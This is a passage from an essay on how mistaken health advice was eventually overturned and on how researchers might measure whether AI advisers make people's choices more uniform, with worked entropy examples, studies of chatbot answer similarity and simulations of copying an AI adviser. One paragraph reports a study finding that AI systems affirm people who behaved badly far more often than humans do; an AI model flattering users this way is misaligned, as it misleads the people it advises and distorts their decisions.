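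Hong Kong offered an outside comparison because parents there traditionally laid babies on their backs. In December 1985 the paediatrician D. P. Davies reported in the *Lancet* that cot death seemed to be rare there, and suggested sleeping position as one possible reason. He and others then investigated more thoroughly (Lee, Chan and colleagues, 1989, *Sudden infant death syndrome in Hong Kong*). According to Wilcox (1995), in *Hong Kong*, pathologists examined 51 infants who had died unexpectedly at home over one year and diagnosed cot death in 21 of them, a rate of 0.3 per 1,000 among more than 70,000 births. In England and Wales, the rate was still 0.6 per 1,000, excluding deaths in the first month, in the year after the government began telling parents not to lay babies on their fronts.

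Hong Kong differed from England in many other ways, and countries counted cot deaths differently. *Cot deaths* (1995), an overview in the BMJ, warns that the data were unreliable everywhere. Sleeping position was also not the only factor within Hong Kong. *A case-control study of unexpected infant death in Hong Kong* (Nelson, To and colleagues, 2006) reports that the rate fell from 0.29 per 1,000 in 1987 to 0.16 or less in 1999–2002, although nearly all babies there were probably already sleeping on their backs. A small comparison within Hong Kong gave stronger evidence of a link with sleeping position. Of 16 infants who died there in 1986–87, 44 per cent usually slept on their fronts, compared with 6 per cent of 32 healthy infants.

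The strongest evidence came from changing the advice. Researchers in Avon published their results in July 1990, and the British government started its "Back to Sleep" campaign in November 1991. The American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents against front sleeping in 1992. Cot deaths then fell by 50 to 70 per cent in many countries as parents stopped laying infants on their fronts. Although this evidence only compares deaths before and after the change, it is fairly reliable because cot death occurs within months of birth and the fall was rapid. *The changing concept of sudden infant death syndrome* (2005) attributes some of the later American decline to doctors recording such deaths under other causes, but that happened years after the first drop.

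Gilbert and colleagues estimate how many deaths the delay caused by assuming that the rate in England and Wales would have been 0.6 per 1,000 all along if parents had received better advice. On that assumption, there were 11,000 extra infant deaths between 1974 and 1991, or nearly 12 a week. They put the number of extra deaths in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia at 50,000 or more. They call the British calculation crude. One problem with it is that rates can change for reasons other than sleeping position, as the Hong Kong figures show.

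The advice also made its own harm harder to see. As with vitamin E, families at lower risk were more likely to follow the advice, so front sleeping looked less dangerous while doctors recommended it and more dangerous once they advised against it. The odds of cot death were 2.95 times as high for babies sleeping on the front as on the back in the earlier studies, and 6.91 times as high in the later ones. Gilbert and colleagues call this a "healthy adopter" effect, though they also consider that bereaved parents may have misreported the sleeping position, or that researchers may have been slower to publish results that contradicted current advice.

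Researchers in the southern Californian study matched each infant who died with a healthy one of the same race, born on the same date in the same hospital. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that if such similar families had all adopted the same advice, this close matching would have hidden the effect of a practice that was killing infants. This is the loss of overlap described earlier. In Avon, however, the difference between healthy infants and those who died was still very large, even though 58 per cent of the healthy infants slept on their fronts.

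### Keeping peanuts from infants

British guidelines in 1998 and American ones in 2000 recommended keeping foods that often cause allergies, such as peanuts, out of the diets of infants at high risk of allergy. *Recent Advances in Management of Pediatric Food Allergy* quotes the British guidelines, which said infants from families with allergies should avoid peanuts until they were three. The idea was that a child who was never exposed to peanuts could not become allergic to them. Yet the prevalence of peanut allergy among children in Britain and North America doubled in ten years.

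In *Early consumption of peanuts in infancy is associated with a low prevalence of peanut allergy* (2008), Du Toit, Katz and colleagues compared Jewish children in London with Jewish children around Tel Aviv, because the two groups had similar ancestry. Schools handed out questionnaires on allergies, and more than 80 per cent came back in each country. In the analysis, 1.85 per cent of the 3,943 British children had a peanut allergy, compared with 0.17 per cent of the 4,657 Israeli children.

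The researchers also asked mothers of 176 infants in the two countries what their babies ate. By nine months, 69 per cent of the Israeli infants were eating peanut, mostly in snacks, compared with 10 per cent of the British infants. Mothers in both countries introduced eggs, wheat, soya and vegetables at similar ages.

The two groups of children differed in more than their exposure to peanuts. About 16 per cent of the British children had eczema, which often goes with food allergies, compared with under 3 per cent of the Israelis. After adjusting for this and other differences, Du Toit and colleagues estimated that peanut allergy was 5.8 times as common in the British group, down from a tenfold difference before adjustment. For egg and milk allergies the adjusted ratios were only 1.8 and 1.3, which suggests that the cause was related to peanuts in particular.

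Tree nuts fit the pattern less well, because allergy to them was 8.4 times as common in the British children, although infants in both countries first ate them at about the same age. The researchers suggest that eating peanuts early may also protect children against other nuts, since some of the proteins are similar. They may be right, but they proposed this after seeing the result.

Peanut allergy was also several times as common among British pupils aged 12 to 18 as among Israelis of that age, even though these pupils had been infants before the 1998 advice. So the comparison showed the effect of a difference in national eating habits that partly predated the official advice. The advice may have strengthened and prolonged the British habit.

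Du Toit and colleagues wrote that the existing recommendations should stay unchanged until randomised trials had reported. One such trial, LEAP (Learning Early About Peanut Allergy), was already under way, inspired by the Israeli comparison. *Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy* (Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) describes the trial. Between 2006 and 2009, the researchers enrolled 640 infants, aged at least four months and under eleven months, who had severe eczema, an egg allergy or both. They pricked each infant's skin with peanut extract to see whether it already reacted, then randomly assigned the infants to eat or avoid peanut until age five. Those in the eating group had at least 6 grams of peanut protein a week, usually as Bamba, a puffed maize and peanut snack. At age five, nearly all the children ate peanut under medical supervision,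 so the researchers did not have to rely on parents' reports to identify allergies.

| Skin test at the start | Allergic at five after avoiding peanut | Allergic at five after eating peanut |
|---|---|---|
| No reaction (530 children) | 13.7% | 1.9% |
| Mild reaction (98 children) | 35.3% | 10.6% |

For the two groups together, the figures were 17 per cent and 3 per cent, according to the LEAP Study's own summary. These results count children in the group to which chance assigned them, even if they did not stick to the diet. The infants most prone to allergy therefore could not distort the comparison by giving up peanuts. Parents knew which group their child was in, because the researchers could not provide a placebo for Bamba. The trial also left out infants at low risk and those with a strong skin reaction, so it could not say what peanut would do to them. (The National Peanut Board, an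 American industry body, helped to fund both the trial and the earlier survey. The researchers report that no peanut manufacturer had a part in designing the trial.)

By then, American and British authorities had already withdrawn the old advice, in 2008 and 2009, because it had shown no benefit, but they had not told parents to give peanut early instead. In Australia, which had given similar advice, most parents went on avoiding peanut in their child's first year, according to InSight+'s *Impact of peanut allergy in Australia*. Australian guidelines recommended early peanut in 2016. InSight+'s *Early peanut exposure embraced by Aussie parents* reports that the share of parents who gave it in the first year rose from 28 per cent in 2007–11 to 88 per cent in 2018–19.

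Peanut allergy has fallen less than the trial might suggest. *Association Between Earlier Introduction of Peanut and Prevalence of Peanut Allergy* (Soriano, Peters and colleagues, 2022) compared 7,209 Australian infants from before and after the 2016 guideline. Peanut allergy affected 3.1 per cent before and 2.6 per cent after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If early peanut cut every child's risk by four-fifths, as it did overall in the trial, the rise from 28 to 88 per cent in the share of infants given it should have lowered the allergy rate to about 1.2 per cent. But the trial studied only infants at high risk, and giving a baby some peanut in its first year is a much weaker treatment than 6 grams of protein a week until age five.

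American results are more encouraging. *Guidelines for Early Food Introduction and Patterns of Food Allergy* (Gabryszewski, Dudley and colleagues, 2025) used the records of paediatric practices to follow children up to the age of three. Doctors diagnosed peanut allergy in 0.79 per cent of those who entered the study before the first new guidelines in 2015, and in 0.45 per cent of those who entered after an extended version in 2017. Diagnoses of any food allergy also fell, from 1.46 to 0.93 per cent.

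These figures also come from a before-and-after comparison. HCPLive's *Early Peanut Introduction Guidelines Linked to Drop in Food Allergy Rates* (2025) reports that when the researchers tested whether peanut allergy diagnoses had departed from their earlier trend, they found only a small drop that was not statistically significant. The same article cites surveys in which only 29 per cent of paediatricians had fully adopted the 2017 guidelines, and 17 per cent of caregivers had followed simpler advice from 2021. It's therefore hard to say how much of the fall came from children eating peanut earlier, and the evidence for introducing peanut early still comes mainly from the trial.

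### Hormones and the heart

Women's bodies make much less oestrogen after the menopause, and doctors prescribe hormones to relieve symptoms such as hot flushes. In the 1990s many doctors also prescribed them to prevent heart disease, because women who took them had fewer heart attacks. In *Postmenopausal Estrogen and Progestin Use and the Risk of Cardiovascular Disease*, Grodstein, Stampfer and colleagues (1996) followed 59,337 women from the Nurses' Health Study, the panel that Oster later used for vitamin E. After adjustment for age and other risk factors, women taking oestrogen with progestin had a 61 per cent lower risk of major coronary disease than those taking no hormones.

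In 1992 the American College of Physicians advised that women at increased risk of heart disease were likely to benefit from hormones. Hersh, Stefanick and Stafford (2004) estimate in *National Use of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy* that about 15 million American women a year were taking them by 1999. Many millions of others were not, so there were plenty of users and non-users to compare.

The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, tested the belief in a randomised trial. It gave 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 either oestrogen with progestin or a placebo. Rossouw, Anderson and colleagues (2002) published the results in *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women*. They stopped the trial early, after an average of 5.2 years, because breast cancer had increased in the hormone group and the harms outweighed the benefits overall. Coronary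 disease was 29 per cent more common in the hormone group, or about 7 extra cases a year for every 10,000 women. Strokes were also more common, but hip fractures were less common. In the final analysis a year later, the increase in coronary disease was 24 per cent, and chance could no longer be ruled out as the cause. The trial therefore gave stronger evidence that the hormones did not protect the heart than that they harmed it.

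Confounding partly explains why the nurses' data had suggested such a large benefit. In *Prior to Use of Estrogen Replacement Therapy, Are Users Healthier than Nonusers?*, Matthews, Kuller and colleagues (1996) followed 541 women from before the menopause. Those who later took hormones had lower blood pressure and weighed less before they started.

Timing is another part of the answer. In the trial, the extra coronary cases were concentrated in the first year. The nurses answered questionnaires every two years, so a nurse who started hormones just after one questionnaire and had a heart attack before the next could be counted as a non-user. Most current users had taken hormones for years without trouble, so comparing them with non-users left out much of the early harm.

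In *Combined Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Disease*, Prentice, Langer and colleagues (2005) examined this in 53,054 women whom the Women's Health Initiative had observed without assigning any treatment. When they adjusted only for age, hormones looked much safer in these women than in the trial. When they also adjusted for other differences between the women and for how long each had been taking hormones, the results for coronary disease were similar to the trial's, but some difference remained for stroke.

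Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) reanalysed the nurses' data in *Observational Studies Analyzed Like Randomized Experiments*. They compared women who had just started hormones with similar women who had not, and counted heart disease from the start of treatment, as in a trial. The 61 per cent reduction disappeared. They estimated a 42 per cent higher risk in the first two years and a 4 per cent lower risk over the whole period, and both estimates were compatible with no effect. They attribute most of the remaining difference between the nurses' results and the trial's to length of follow-up and to age, since women in the trial had typically passed the menopause longer ago. Hormones may affect the heart differently in women who start soon after the menopause, but the evidence for this in the nurses' data was weak.

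This is a problem for the argument that natural variation should be protected so that people can learn from it. The researchers were skilled and had abundant variation to study, but they still reached the wrong conclusion. Although the reanalyses show that the same data could have given a better answer, the people who did them already knew what the trial had found. Without the trial, it would have been hard to know which of several reasonable analyses to believe.

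### What slowed the corrections

Differences between countries raised or strengthened the suspicion that the advice on front sleeping and peanuts was wrong. These differences had nothing to do with research: parents in Hong Kong were following a tradition, and Israeli parents were buying a popular snack. If parents in all these places had trusted the same adviser, both differences might have disappeared. Researchers could still have made comparisons within countries, but for cot death these were useless in southern California, though good enough in Avon.

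Randomised trials settled the questions about peanuts and hormones. Nobody ran one for cot death, but the sudden change in advice served much the same purpose. The authorities would have learned more, and perhaps sooner, if they had first changed the advice in a few randomly chosen regions.

A lack of comparisons explains only part of the delay. Pooling the published studies would have given statistically significant evidence against front sleeping about two decades before the British campaign, but nobody had combined them. In 1998, a trial of hormones in 2,763 women who already had heart disease found no overall protection (Hulley, Grady and colleagues, in *Randomized Trial of Estrogen Plus Progestin for Secondary Prevention of Coronary Heart Disease in Postmenopausal Women*). Hersh and colleagues found that American hormone prescriptions nevertheless held steady until the larger trial's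 results came out in July 2002, and then fell sharply. More attention to the existing evidence could have shortened these delays, but more varied choices would not have.

Three hand-picked cases cannot show how often advice is wrong or how long errors usually last. All three are also errors that somebody eventually found. The errors that nobody has noticed may well be the ones for which there were the fewest comparisons.

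The outcomes in these cases were also unusually easy to record. Cot death happens in the first year of life, peanut allergy usually appears in early childhood, and doctors can diagnose a heart attack. Even so, the British authorities did not register cot death as a separate cause until 1971, and many experts attributed the rise that followed to doctors relabelling deaths they would earlier have blamed on respiratory disease. Clear evidence that the rise was real did not appear until the 1990s. A similar rise in loneliness or regret would be even easier to dismiss, because no death certificate or skin test records wellbeing at 55.

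## Measuring how uniform AI guidance and people's choices have become

Parents in Hong Kong and Israel provided useful comparisons because they were not doing what doctors in England recommended. To tell whether AI advisers are removing differences like these, researchers have to measure three things: how similar the advice to different people is, how many people follow it, and how much more alike people's choices are than they would be without AI.

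Each of these can be high while the next is low. A chatbot could tell every school-leaver to study computer science, and they could all ignore it. Or they could all follow the advice when most would have studied computer science anyway, so that it changed little. Something like this happened in Dane County, where the judge mostly agreed with the bail algorithm but would usually have made the same decision without it. To measure convergence, researchers therefore need a baseline of what similar people choose without AI advice.

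### The effective number of options

The simplest measure of how alike people's choices are is concentration, the share who make the most common choice. It leaves out everyone else, though. If 40 per cent of students take one subject, the other 60 per cent might divide between two subjects or spread over thirty. A fuller measure starts from Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of people who choose option i. The effective number of options is exp(H). It equals 1 when everyone chooses the same thing, and k when k options are equally popular. For an uneven spread, it is the number of equally popular options that would have the same entropy.

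Suppose that school-leavers, left to themselves, would spread evenly over ten subjects, one of which is computer science. A chatbot recommends computer science to 90 per cent of those who ask. It recommends each of ten other subjects to 1 per cent (the remaining nine, plus one that nobody would otherwise have picked). The entropy of its advice is

H = −0.9 ln 0.9 − 10 × 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.56,

so exp(H) is about 1.7. The chatbot names eleven subjects, but its advice is narrower than that of an adviser who recommends two subjects equally often.

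Suppose that 40 per cent of school-leavers ask the chatbot and three-quarters of those follow its advice, while everyone else chooses as before. Then 30 per cent of all school-leavers follow the advice, and the share studying computer science is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 34 per cent. Their choices still amount to 8.2 effective subjects. The table shows the results at other levels.

| Share of all school-leavers who follow the advice | Share who study computer science | Effective number of subjects |
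|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10.0 |
| 30% | 34% | 8.2 |
| 60% | 58% | 5.1 |
| 90% | 82% | 2.4 |
| 100% | 90% | 1.7 |

If 30 per cent of school-leavers follow the advice, the share studying computer science rises from 10 to 34 per cent. That more even split may even make it easier to judge whether computer science is a good choice, as long as those who follow the advice resemble those who don't. But comparing the other subjects becomes harder. Of 10,000 school-leavers, 1,000 would originally have studied history and 1,000 chemistry. If everyone follows the advice, only 100 study each, making it hard to tell whether the chatbot was wrong to rank history no higher than chemistry.

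The effective number depends on how the researcher lists the options. For example, counting software engineering as a separate subject would raise it. The number also doesn't reflect who chooses what, so it can stay high even when tailored advice has removed overlap.

### How similar the advice is

The 90 per cent in the example is realistic, at least for some ways of asking. Cody Collier put everyday questions to 65 models from 30 companies and recorded 127,918 answers. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) reports that 90 per cent of the answers about what to study were computer science. When Collier asked for a book that would change his life, 73 per cent named *Man's Search for Meaning*. When he asked where to put $10,000, 98 per cent of the answers that named anything named an index fund, which holds a broad range of shares at low cost. Telling the models to avoid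 the obvious answer did not restore variety, because they then gave the same second choice. Giving them details that nobody else would supply, or a random number to choose with, did change the answer.

This is one person's work and has not been peer reviewed. Neely mentions an independent recount of the published data, which produced slightly different figures but the same pattern. A recount can't show whether Collier's questions resemble the ones people ask. He also queried the models directly, without the background instructions or memory of earlier conversations that a chatbot may have.

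People mostly use one product rather than spreading their use across 65 models. ChatGPT had 77 per cent of the traffic to the 60 largest generative AI tools in April 2025, according to a figure that Xiaoxue He (2026) cites in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*. How often ChatGPT repeats itself therefore matters more than how often other models agree with it. If it gave everyone the same answer, most people would get that answer even if every other model disagreed.

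Collier's percentages also lack a human baseline. Many financial advisers would recommend an index fund too, and books on infant care often gave the same advice long before chatbots existed. If school careers advisers already recommended computer science to 80 per cent of pupils, a chatbot that recommends it 90 per cent of the time would change little.

The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes a study that compared the variety of information from 27 models with that from an ordinary Google search. The researchers asked the models about 155 topics, including marriage, nuclear weapons and K-pop. They worded the request on each topic in 200 ways, based on questions from real users, and collected about 70 million separate claims from the answers. Every model gave less varied information than Google. The most varied, OpenAI's GPT-5, fell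 short by at least 18.7 per cent.

That gap is modest compared with Collier's figures, but the two tests measure different things. The Copenhagen researchers counted claims about a topic, and two people who read the same facts about marriage can still disagree about whether to marry. The Google baseline may also overstate the variety people see, because a search returns many pages and most people read only a few.

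A better-known study, "Artificial Hivemind" (2025), found that more than 70 models gave similar answers to brainstorming and creative writing prompts, according to KQED's *The AI 'Hivemind'*. It won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The researchers drew 26,070 open-ended questions from real conversations, according to oswarld's *AI keeps getting smarter but it's starting to think alike*. Examples include requests for one thing that gives life meaning and for a pun about peanuts. Similar answers to such questions may influence what people think, but they don't recommend an option as "study computer science" does.

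Open-ended answers are also hard to compare. Kayser-Bril (2025), in *Are all LLMs the same?*, tried to measure how similar different models' texts are and concluded that measuring meaning is close to impossible. Counting recommendations avoids much of this problem, because a recommendation of an index fund counts as the same option whether the answer is a paragraph or a page long.

PsyPost's *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* reports that Wenger, a researcher at Duke University, and her colleagues gave creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people, and that the models' results were surprisingly homogeneous. Wenger thinks models from competing companies agree because their makers train most of them on roughly the same text from the internet. If she is right, someone who consults a second chatbot to check the first gains less than they might expect.

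Financial advice offers evidence on whether AI guidance stays uniform when people ask in their own words. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) describes a study in which 1,000 people wrote prompts describing their situation and asking how much to save and how to invest. The researchers gave these prompts to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash on behalf of simulated people in similar situations, and followed each simulated life from age 22 to 90. The models consistently recommended saving more during working years, investing heavily in diversified stock funds and cutting back on shares after 45.

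The models also kept raising the same topics whether or not people had asked about them. Only 6 per cent of people mentioned liquidity (how quickly they could get at their money), but 83 per cent of the answers did. For saving, the figures were 20 and 76 per cent. Outcomes still differed sharply between groups. Economists would approve of most of the advice, so it may be uniform because it is sensible.

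Changing a question slightly can change the answer that AI models agree on. They will probably suggest an index fund to someone who asks where to put $10,000, but Nvidia to someone who asks which shares to buy. Researchers at the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American institute, asked ChatGPT, Grok, Claude and Gemini to build share portfolios, using prompts like those of ordinary investors. 余 reports in *AI選股致命傷！美NBER研究示警* that nearly all the models chose Nvidia, a chipmaker. Semiconductor companies made up 41 per cent of the portfolios on average, about twice their weight in the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The models seemed to pick whichever companies were in the news, as their picks had almost ten times as many articles about them as the average listed company. The results are preliminary, and those for three of the four models cover only about four weeks of trading.

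### Where the answers differ

Tests like Collier's may exaggerate how uniform advice is in everyday use. Artificial Advice, a website that tallies models' answers to requests for advice, lists several reasons. Its tests omit the web searches a chatbot can run before answering. They ask for one short answer, whereas in everyday use a chatbot might ask a question back or lay out several options. A separate model then sorts each answer into a category, which can turn a hesitant "probably yes" into a "yes". The site also stops early when a model's answers agree and otherwise keeps asking until some consensus appears, which probably overstates agreement.

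*The AIs seem like EAs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates how much it matters whether models are pressed for an answer. When the author asked models where they would give money, their answers clearly reflected effective altruism, a movement that compares charities by how much good they do with each donation. When asked which jobs are morally best, the models usually hedged and recommended nothing in particular, so the author tried telling them to pick an answer. People who receive only a balanced list of considerations still have to decide for themselves, and they will probably make different choices.

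Some tests find substantial disagreement between models even when the prompt requires an answer. Magic Numbers' *AI Model Groupthink* (2026) reports on a tool that prompts 12 models for their top three of anything, such as castles in Ireland or things to do in a city. Each model gets a score between 0 and 1 for agreement with the consensus of the other eleven. A DeepSeek model scored highest, at 0.59, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku scored lowest, at 0.32. Chinese models averaged 0.47 and American ones 0.38.

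These scores make the models look more independent than they are. A model gets full credit for naming a consensus item in the right place and half credit for naming it in the wrong place. A model that named the same three castles as the others, but put each in the wrong place, would score only 0.5. Whether the same castle usually comes first matters more for learning which choices work, and an average score cannot show that. The tool is also a hobby project, and the models it queries are mostly small, cheap ones.

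Answers can also change within hours. Vikati and Ong, in *Why AI Product Recommendations Keep Changing*, asked ChatGPT for the best travel credit card with no annual fee. It first recommended a Bank of America card, then a Chase card a few hours later, and later still a Bilt card. Google's AI Mode consistently recommended a Discover card. This is an anecdote about a single question, and it doesn't show whether the answer varied randomly between users or changed for everyone at once. Random variation between users would be much more useful to researchers.

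The clearest example of models disagreeing comes from trading contests. In Alpha Arena, a startup gave eight leading models $10,000 each per contest to trade American technology shares for two weeks. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that, given the same prompt, one Grok model made 158 trades and Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418. Claude mostly bet on prices rising, Gemini would also bet on them falling, and Qwen took big risks with borrowed money. A contest like this requires hundreds of decisions in a row, so small differences between models have more chances to build up than when a person asks once what to study.

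It is unclear whether newer models will give more varied answers. GPT-5, released in August 2025, gave the most varied answers of the 27 models in the Copenhagen study, but it is only one model. A simulation by the economist Andrew Lo and his colleagues, summarised in Klement's *The downside of AI for investment analysis*, found signs of the opposite. Seven models valued a share in 64 scenarios with different prices, analysts' opinions and volatility, and the more capable the model, the less its valuation changed between scenarios. Both results could be right, because Lo's team measured how much each model's valuations changed, while the Copenhagen researchers measured how many different claims a model made.

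### How many people follow the advice

In a randomised study in 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute had 2,302 people talk to a version of ChatGPT for 20 minutes. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* reports that two weeks later, 75 per cent said they had followed its advice. For severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations, the figure was 60 per cent. If 60 per cent of the school-leavers in the example followed the advice, instead of three-quarters, the share studying computer science would fall from 34 to 29 per cent.

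These rates are high, but they are based on what participants told the researchers who had arranged the conversation. Some participants may have overstated what they did, and others may have been planning to do it anyway.

The conversations also improved people's wellbeing, but the effect disappeared within two to three weeks. It was the same whether people had discussed a personal problem or a casual interest, which suggests that any improvement came from the conversation and not from the advice. People will therefore follow advice without getting any lasting benefit that they could notice, so they can't be relied on to drop bad advice quickly. This finding doesn't show whether the advice was good in the long run, because someone who changes career may feel worse for a year and better for the following twenty.

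People may follow AI advice closely without making more similar choices if chatbots tell them what they want to hear. Popular Science also describes a Stanford study, published in *Science* in 2026, in which leading AI systems affirmed people who had behaved badly 49 per cent more often than humans did. An agreeable chatbot might tell someone who is eager to leave town to go, and tell someone who is reluctant to leave to stay. If both followed its advice, their choices would still differ, but the difference would be confounded by what they already wanted.

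How much AI affects a whole population also depends on how many people ask it. More than half of American and British adults have asked AI for financial advice, according to MIT Sloan. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) examined how often people let a chatbot settle a personal question, such as whether to quit a job or whether a relationship is right for them. In 68,000 prompts from public collections, this became more common between 2023 and 2026 and was more common among younger users. The researchers also analysed 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people, who were often unaware that they used chatbots in this way. Surveys may therefore underestimate how much people rely on AI.

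In June 2026 Alibaba's Qwen launched an agent that writes university application plans for students in China, based on their exam score, rank and a few preferences. *AI 能生成一百种人生，却不能多给你一条退路* (wiwi, 2026) reports that the agent generated 15 million plans in its first five days, and that Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance are developing similar tools. Fewer than 15 million students received plans if some asked for several. The figure also doesn't show how similar the plans were or how many students submitted them.

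### How far choices have converged

Two studies compare choices made with AI against a baseline without it. In the first part of *The Basic B*** Effect*, GPT-4o made choices on behalf of 1,000 American Facebook users, picking one page from each of up to 50 pairs of pages the user already followed. A generic agent knew nothing about the user, while a personalised one knew the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their status updates. The baseline was a random pick from each pair. In the second part, 348 people chose films, books and podcasts from catalogues of 150 each, and agents running on GPT-5-mini then chose for them from the same catalogues.

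The researchers scored a set of choices as more distinctive when the chosen items were less popular. To measure how evenly the set covered different topics, they divided its entropy by the maximum possible entropy. The table gives the difference between the agents' choices and the baseline, in standard deviations.

| | Generic agent | Personalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook pages: distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 |
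| Facebook pages: spread of one person's topics | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| Films, books and podcasts: distinctiveness | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Films, books and podcasts: spread of one person's topics | +0.29 | no clear difference |

Only the rows on distinctiveness are relevant to lost comparisons. If a personalised agent picks only westerns for one man, his viewing becomes narrower, but researchers can still compare him with people who watch something else. The generic agent made choices much less distinctive when it could pick from a whole catalogue, as expected, because it had no information for picking different films for different people. The effect for Facebook pages was small, partly because the agent could only choose among pages the user already liked.

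In the second part, the personalised agents instead chose less popular items than people chose for themselves. So tailoring can prevent convergence on a few favourites, at least in matters of taste. But it did not simply preserve the differences between people. Those who made unusual choices were generally no more likely than others to receive unusual ones from their agents, except when the agents had seen their earlier choices of the same kind.

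The design counts whatever the agent picks as the person's choice, so it assumes that people always follow the AI. The second part also tested a milder form of influence, in which participants chose films for themselves. Some saw the catalogue in an order ChatGPT had chosen, either for everyone or for them individually, and others saw it in random order. The order made almost no difference to how distinctive or varied their choices were. People who only see an AI's ranking may therefore converge far less than people who let an AI decide. But choosing a film is a poor model of choosing a career, because people can't sample careers in an evening and may rely more heavily on advice.

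Xiaoxue He studied what people do with real money when AI advice suddenly becomes unavailable. ChatGPT went down completely 21 times in 2023 and 2024 while the American stock market was open, and each outage is a natural experiment. The study covers 2,340 stocks and compares each five-minute interval during an outage with the same interval on the previous five trading days.

During ChatGPT outages, small investors made 6.3 per cent fewer trades, so some evidently rely on it. Trading patterns also suggested that investors disagreed more about individual shares, and the prices of different shares moved together less. The main pattern of shared movement across the market explained 11.4 per cent of the variation in returns during outages and 17.0 per cent at other times. Xiaoxue He concludes that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike.

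The evidence for that conclusion is indirect. The study infers disagreement from how much people trade, and has no record of what any investor asked ChatGPT, what it answered or what the investor then bought. If ChatGPT led investors to buy or sell together, one might expect the gap between buying and selling to shrink during outages, but its size did not change significantly. The gap did become more volatile without ChatGPT, which Xiaoxue He takes as a sign that the chatbot normally coordinates trading. Some investors may have switched to another AI tool during an outage, in which case the study understates the effect of AI as a whole.

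Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, links AI use more directly to what investors own, finding that adopting an AI assistant raised investment in index funds relative to individual shares by 7.6 percentage points. This shift matches the answer that Collier's models gave almost unanimously, but it falls far short of 98 per cent of investors making the same choice.

None of these studies measures whether AI has made people more alike in what they study, which careers they enter, whether and when they marry, how many children they have or where they live. Yet natural variation matters most in these choices. The existing evidence covers only the steps before convergence. Models give the same subject when a tester forces them to choose, people say they follow most of the advice they get, and more people are asking AI for advice.

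Some of these choices would be fairly easy to measure, at least roughly. Universities record how many students enter each subject, so a researcher could calculate the effective number of subjects for each year before and after chatbots became popular. It would be harder to tell how much of any change was due to chatbots, because computer science, for example, can also gain students when salaries rise and lose them when people expect AI to take programmers' jobs. Chatbot outages would not help separate these causes, because a student can wait until the service returns, whereas an investor who wants to trade in the next five minutes may have to do without ChatGPT.

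## Whether a population that copies its AI adviser stops learning

Even if researchers showed that AI has made people's choices more alike, they would still need to know how that affects learning. Some have studied this with mathematical models of populations that can copy advice that is easy to get. In some of the models learning slows without stopping, and in others people settle permanently on a wrong answer. Researchers have also proved that an adviser that never experiments can learn roughly as fast as any adviser could. Whether these results apply to advice about long-run wellbeing depends on each model's assumptions.

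### Copying a free adviser

Suppose one choice is right for everybody and earns 10 points for anyone who makes it. People can investigate for themselves, which always reveals the right choice but loses them 3 points, or copy a random person from the year before, which loses them nothing. Each year there is a 1 per cent chance that the world changes and a different choice becomes right. If everyone investigates, everyone chooses correctly and ends up with 7 points.

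The first few copiers average nearly 10 points because almost anyone they copy is right, so other people start copying too. But copiers discover nothing. When the world changes, only investigators find the new right choice, and it spreads slowly if there are few of them. Copying therefore becomes less rewarding as it becomes more common, and it stops spreading once copiers average 7 points, the same as investigators. Everyone is then exactly as well off as if copying had been impossible.

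This is Rogers' paradox, which the anthropologist Alan Rogers described in 1988. In the example, people are no worse off than before, but they know less. Only about 71 per cent make the right choice, and only about 2 per cent still investigate. Learning doesn't stop altogether, because if investigators became any rarer, copying would yield less than 7 points and some copiers would go back to investigating.

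*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) adds an AI adviser to a model of this type. Each step of the simulation works as follows.

1. There are 1,000 simulated people, or agents, and one behaviour is best. With a probability of 1 per cent, the world changes and a different behaviour becomes best.
2. Each agent learns for itself, copies another agent at random or asks the AI. Learning for itself would succeed 66 per cent of the time, but a cost of 5 per cent lowers this to 62.7 per cent. Copying and asking the AI are free.
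3. Agents with the best behaviour have a 93 per cent chance of surviving, and the others have an 85 per cent chance.
4. New agents replace those that died and inherit a way of learning from the survivors, so ways of learning that work well spread.
5. The AI updates to match the population. If 58 per cent of agents have the best behaviour, the AI's advice is right 58 per cent of the time.

Without copying or AI, the long-run average level of adaptation is 0.627 × 0.93, or about 0.58. Adding the AI leaves it at about 0.58, even if using the AI takes less effort or is more reliable than copying another agent. The AI contains only what the population has already learned, so consulting it spreads existing knowledge without adding any.

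Collins and colleagues then tried several remedies.

| Remedy | Effect on average adaptation |
|---|---|
| Make the AI unavailable when agents would do better to learn for themselves | None, though agents rely on the AI much less |
| Let agents reject a bad answer from the AI and learn for themselves instead | Higher, but less so if the world changes quickly |
| Change how often the AI updates | Lower if updates are rare, but little gain from very frequent ones |
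| Let the AI learn directly from the world | Much higher if it usually succeeds, but lower if it is often wrong and agents don't reject its bad answers |

Rejecting bad answers works well because it gives each agent two chances. If the AI is right 58 per cent of the time and the agent's own efforts succeed 62.7 per cent of the time, the agent fails only when both fail, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.42 × 0.373, or about 84 per cent. But the agent must recognise a bad answer as soon as it gets one. Someone who asks for a recipe may be able to do that, but the 25-year-old with a job offer in the capital can't tell from the answer whether it is wrong about her life at 55.

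The same difficulty arises if the AI learns for itself. An AI system can test computer code by running it, but to learn which marriages last, it has to wait for people to live through them and then compare couples who made different choices.

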